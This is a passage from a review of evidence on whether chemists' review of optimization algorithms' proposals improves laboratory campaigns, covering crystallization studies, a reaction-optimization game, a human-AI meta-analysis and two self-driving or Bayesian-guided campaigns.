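|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 68.1% | – |
| Algorithm | 82.4% | 27 and 32 |
| PhD students | 77.1% | 26 and 47 |
| Random choice | 68.7% | 4 and 2 |

Whether the students or the algorithm did better depends on the measure. One student found far more crystals than either algorithm run, but did so in small steps around conditions already known to work. The algorithm went straight to the predicted boundary between crystals and no crystals, and covered about six times as much of the crystallizing region as the students. Duros and colleagues argue that breadth matters more here, which is reasonable because the students were told to find the range of conditions that work. A laboratory that only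 needed crystals might have preferred the student's approach. Laboratories should choose their measure before the campaign, because afterwards they can probably find one that favours either side.

The students also tended to abandon a direction after a few failures, whereas the algorithm kept going. The students' behavior resembles that of the chemist who stops approving exploratory proposals after one poor yield.

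The follow-up study, *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2019), tested a form of expert review. The algorithm listed 20 experiments in each round, and a chemist picked 10 to run. Three such chemist-algorithm teams each did 100 experiments on the same compound. From a starting point of 66.5%, their prediction accuracy rose to an average of 75.6%, compared with 71.8% for the algorithm alone and 66.3% for people alone. The teams also explored about a third more of the crystallizing region than the algorithm did alone.

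This is one of very few studies in which chemists chose from an algorithm's proposals and a real laboratory ran the experiments they picked. The result is encouraging, but the study has several weaknesses.

The comparison included only three team runs and two algorithm runs. On one measure of exploration, all three team runs ranked above both algorithm runs. If the two approaches were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in ten.

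The test data may have favoured the teams. Duros and colleagues measured accuracy on 989 experiments, which equals the 89 starting results plus 100 from each of the nine runs. If the test data consisted of those results, each method was tested partly on its own data, and the teams supplied 300 of the experiments while the algorithm supplied 200.

The choice of test data clearly matters. The runs without teams appear to be the 2017 ones, scored again on this larger set. The students' experiments improved accuracy by 9 points in the first study but not at all in the second.

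The most important missing comparison is one in which software picked 10 of the 20 proposals at random. In the 2017 runs, the algorithm chose 10 experiments per round, so the teams had a longer list as well as a chemist. Savage and del Rio Chanona's simulations showed that random choice from a varied shortlist can match or beat an algorithm's first choice. The teams' advantage could therefore have come from the longer list rather than the chemist's judgment.

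In every round, the laboratory discarded the 10 experiments the chemists did not select, for a total of 300 across the three teams. Running a random 30 of these would have increased the teams' number of experiments by 10% and shown directly whether the chemists had picked the more informative half of each list.

### Replaying choices where every result is known

If a laboratory measures every combination in a parameter space beforehand, it can look up the result of any experiment in that space, including one that the expert rejects. Chemists can then play through a campaign in an hour, and simulating hundreds of campaigns takes almost no further resources.

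The best-known dataset of this kind comes from *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021). The team measured all 1,728 combinations of conditions for a direct arylation, then turned the data into an online game for chemists and engineers. In that game, described earlier, 50 experts led at first, but Bayesian optimization soon overtook them.

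A draft of the paper, quoted in the *Peer Review File* (2021), reported that only about half of the players came within 1% of the best yield, while the optimizer always exceeded 99%. One referee objected that the draft gave no repeat measurements to show that yields of 99% and 100% really differ. For many laboratories, the optimizer's greater reliability would matter more than the last percentage point of yield.

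The same referee objected that the players chose their first experiments while the optimizer began at random. The players' early lead therefore shows only that they beat random choice, and doesn't establish that they beat Bayesian optimization. The published study also includes optimizer runs that started from the players' first choices, and it concludes that the optimizer's results depended less on the starting data than the players' did.

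Another objection was that the problem was too easy. A laboratory that can measure all 1,728 combinations doesn't need an optimizer to find the best one, and real searches may involve millions. Nobody can build a complete dataset for those, so replays will always test people on relatively small problems. The second referee was more favourable and valued the game for exposing the experts' biases, such as their tendency to avoid unfamiliar ligands even when there was some evidence in the data that they were worth trying.

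The main limitation for evaluating expert review is that the players chose without seeing any recommendations, so they had nothing to approve or override. The first referee pointed out that the draft contained no evidence that people and the optimizer together would do better than either alone.

The same dataset could supply that evidence. A laboratory could let players override the optimizer's proposals and look up both results for each override. In the earlier example, it would then know all 20 differences instead of 8. It could also add runs in which software overrode proposals at random, to check whether any improvement came from the players' judgment.

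Oliveira, Silva and Valente (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization Applied to Chemical Reaction Optimization*, ran a partial test of this kind at Hovione, a drug manufacturer. They built a "virtual lab" on the arylation data, adding calculated impurities and a score for environmental impact. Some scientists used Bayesian optimization and others didn't. All but one reached at least one of the best available compromises between yield and environmental score, so final outcomes did little to distinguish good strategies from poor ones. The number of experiments each scientist needed would have been a more sensitive measure.

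Scientists using the optimizer took very different paths through the search, although it could have run without them. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that human input can improve or worsen the algorithm's performance. Their conference abstract gives no participant numbers or effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether improvement or harm was more common.

Replays also leave out the best reasons for overriding. A player looking at a screen can't notice that a solution has turned brown, that a pump is failing or that a sample was badly made. The player can contribute only general chemical knowledge and a different reading of the same data. If experts do poorly in a replay, the laboratory learns that it shouldn't let them replace proposals on a hunch, but it learns much less about overrides based on something they saw at the bench.

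### Comparing the team with the better partner

A test of expert review should compare the expert alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. If it omits the algorithm alone, a laboratory could find that its chemists do better with the algorithm and conclude that the combination works best, even though the algorithm would have done better by itself.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 measured effects. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval, 0.07 to 0.39). If final yields had a standard deviation of 5 points across campaigns, that would be a loss of about 1 point.

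When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. A plausible explanation is that people who know more than the AI can tell when to ignore it, while people who know less override good advice and accept bad advice.

The meta-analysis also found that human-AI combinations lost performance on tasks that involved making a decision and did significantly better on those that involved creating something. Approving or rejecting a proposal is a decision, but designing a replacement experiment is arguably closer to creation, so the meta-analysis gives no clear forecast for a laboratory that lets its experts do both.

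The experiments came from many fields, and few resemble a campaign in which each result informs the next choice. They also predate the AI systems of the past three years. If the pattern holds, review will become less likely to improve results as algorithms get better, because the expert will less often outperform the algorithm.

Evidence from closer to the laboratory partly fits the pattern. Combining the battery researchers with an algorithm worked best on electrolytes where the researchers' knowledge was a better guide than Bayesian optimization, and could backfire where it was a worse one. But in the 2025 wildfire game, people choosing from the AI agent's restricted list slightly outperformed the agent, even though the agent was much the stronger partner. How a system combines human and AI choices can therefore matter as much as which partner is stronger.

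*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a well-known paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, is not usable as evidence. It reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the discovery of new materials at a large company, and it attributed much of the difference between scientists to how well they judged the AI's suggestions. That finding would have been direct evidence on the value of expert review by working scientists.

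In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT stated that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and no confidence in the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and from the journal considering it. Because the university doesn't vouch for the data, readers can't correct for the problem by adjusting the analysis. Reviews and news articles written before the statement may repeat the paper's figures, which are no more reliable there.

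### Real campaigns without a comparison

Successful campaigns often serve as evidence for collaboration between people and AI. They can show that such collaboration is practical, but without a comparison arm they can't show what the people contributed.

*Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A self-driving laboratory called Polybot made films of a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons, built transistors from them and measured their performance. Each film's score was a measure of how easily charge moves through it, multiplied by how much charge it can store per unit of volume. Polybot varied the solution's concentration, the coating temperature and speed, and the width of tiny grooves in the surface beneath the film, which gave 4,320 possible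 combinations.

Scientists supervised this campaign from outside the loop. They watched the output of a program called the AI adviser and could change the search at any time. The program tracked progress, compared several types of surrogate model and estimated which parameters mattered most.

The search began with 21 spread-out sets of conditions and then used Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process. Scores rose over the first 12 trials and then stalled. The adviser detected the stall and suggested a random forest instead, and the scientists switched. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *“AI adviser” accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials*, the adviser also found that coating speed contributed most to performance, so the scientists widened its range. About 20 trials later, Polybot reached the campaign's best score of 1,275. The campaign took 64 experiments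 in total.

The headline figure is a 150% improvement, but this is relative to spin-coating, a standard way of making such films. It is not relative to the same campaign without human decisions. The other percentages that Dai and colleagues report make it possible to estimate the best score at each stage:

| Stage | Best score (approximate) | Gain over spin-coating |
|---|---|---|
| Spin-coating | 510 | – |
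| 21 initial conditions | 850 | 67% |
| Bayesian optimization with the first model | 980 | 92% |
| After the scientists' changes | 1,275 | 150% |

Much of the gain came before anyone acted on the adviser's suggestions. The initial conditions, which involved no optimization, already beat spin-coating by about two-thirds. The trials after the changes raised the best score by a further 30%, which is the most the scientists' decisions could have contributed.

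In the campaign's one comparison, the researchers also continued the search with the original Gaussian process, and its scores kept falling. This suggests that switching models helped, but the researchers ran each version only once. Both versions seem to have used the revised parameter ranges, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of widening the coating speed range.

Both versions included human judgment. The scientists switched to the model that the adviser had recommended, so a program that automatically accepted every recommendation would have made the same switch. Their judgment may have mattered more in deciding how far to widen the range, but no run in the campaign tested this. The campaign is good evidence for monitoring a search and changing the model when progress stalls, but not for requiring a person to approve the change.

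A third version that applied the adviser's suggestions automatically would have tested that. In Dailing's *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*, a University of Chicago article about the project, the researchers explain that the adviser prompts people, who then decide whether to act. A laboratory using such a system could record every prompt and whether anyone followed it. When the scientists declined a suggestion, the laboratory could still try it in a short side branch and compare the results.

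The other campaign, described in *Discovery of novel glycosylation methods using Bayesian optimization* (Faurschou and Pedersen, 2025), involved a reaction that joins a sugar to another molecule. The product has two forms, α and β, and chemists usually want only one of them. The algorithm controlled 11 parameters, including the solvent mixture, the acid and an added lithium salt. It began with 10 random experiments and then proposed batches of five, which the researchers ran by hand at an ordinary laboratory bench.

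After 55 experiments aimed at the β form, the researchers decided to search for the α form as well. Each later batch had two experiments for β and three for α, and the campaign ended after 75 experiments. One of the best β results had a yield of 96%, with 82% of the product in the β form. For the α form, the researchers chose conditions that gave a 76% yield, with 93% of the product in the α form.

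Faurschou and Pedersen call this a human-in-the-loop setup, but they mean that people carried out the experiments. They report no rejected proposals. When they couldn't match the proposed amounts exactly, they gave the algorithm the conditions they had actually used, which is good practice but isn't an override. People shaped the campaign by choosing the parameters, allowing only mild acids, adding the second goal and deciding to stop.

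The campaign also had no comparison arm, with or without human judgment. When each experiment is scored by multiplying its yield by the share of the desired form, the best β score rose from 60% among the 10 random experiments to 80% later on. But the highest α score in the campaign, 84%, came from one of those random experiments, which had a 96% yield with 87% α. The later search found conditions that gave a purer α product but a lower yield. Only 12 experiments targeted the α form, so this is a weak test of the algorithm, but it shows that we can't tell from a good final result how much the guided search added, let alone how much the people did.

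A laboratory working in batches of five could learn more by recording every override and reserving one place in every second batch for a rejected proposal, which the software would pick at random. A campaign of this length has 13 batches after the initial experiments, so this would produce about six comparisons between a rejected experiment and its replacement, using less than a tenth of the 75 experiments.
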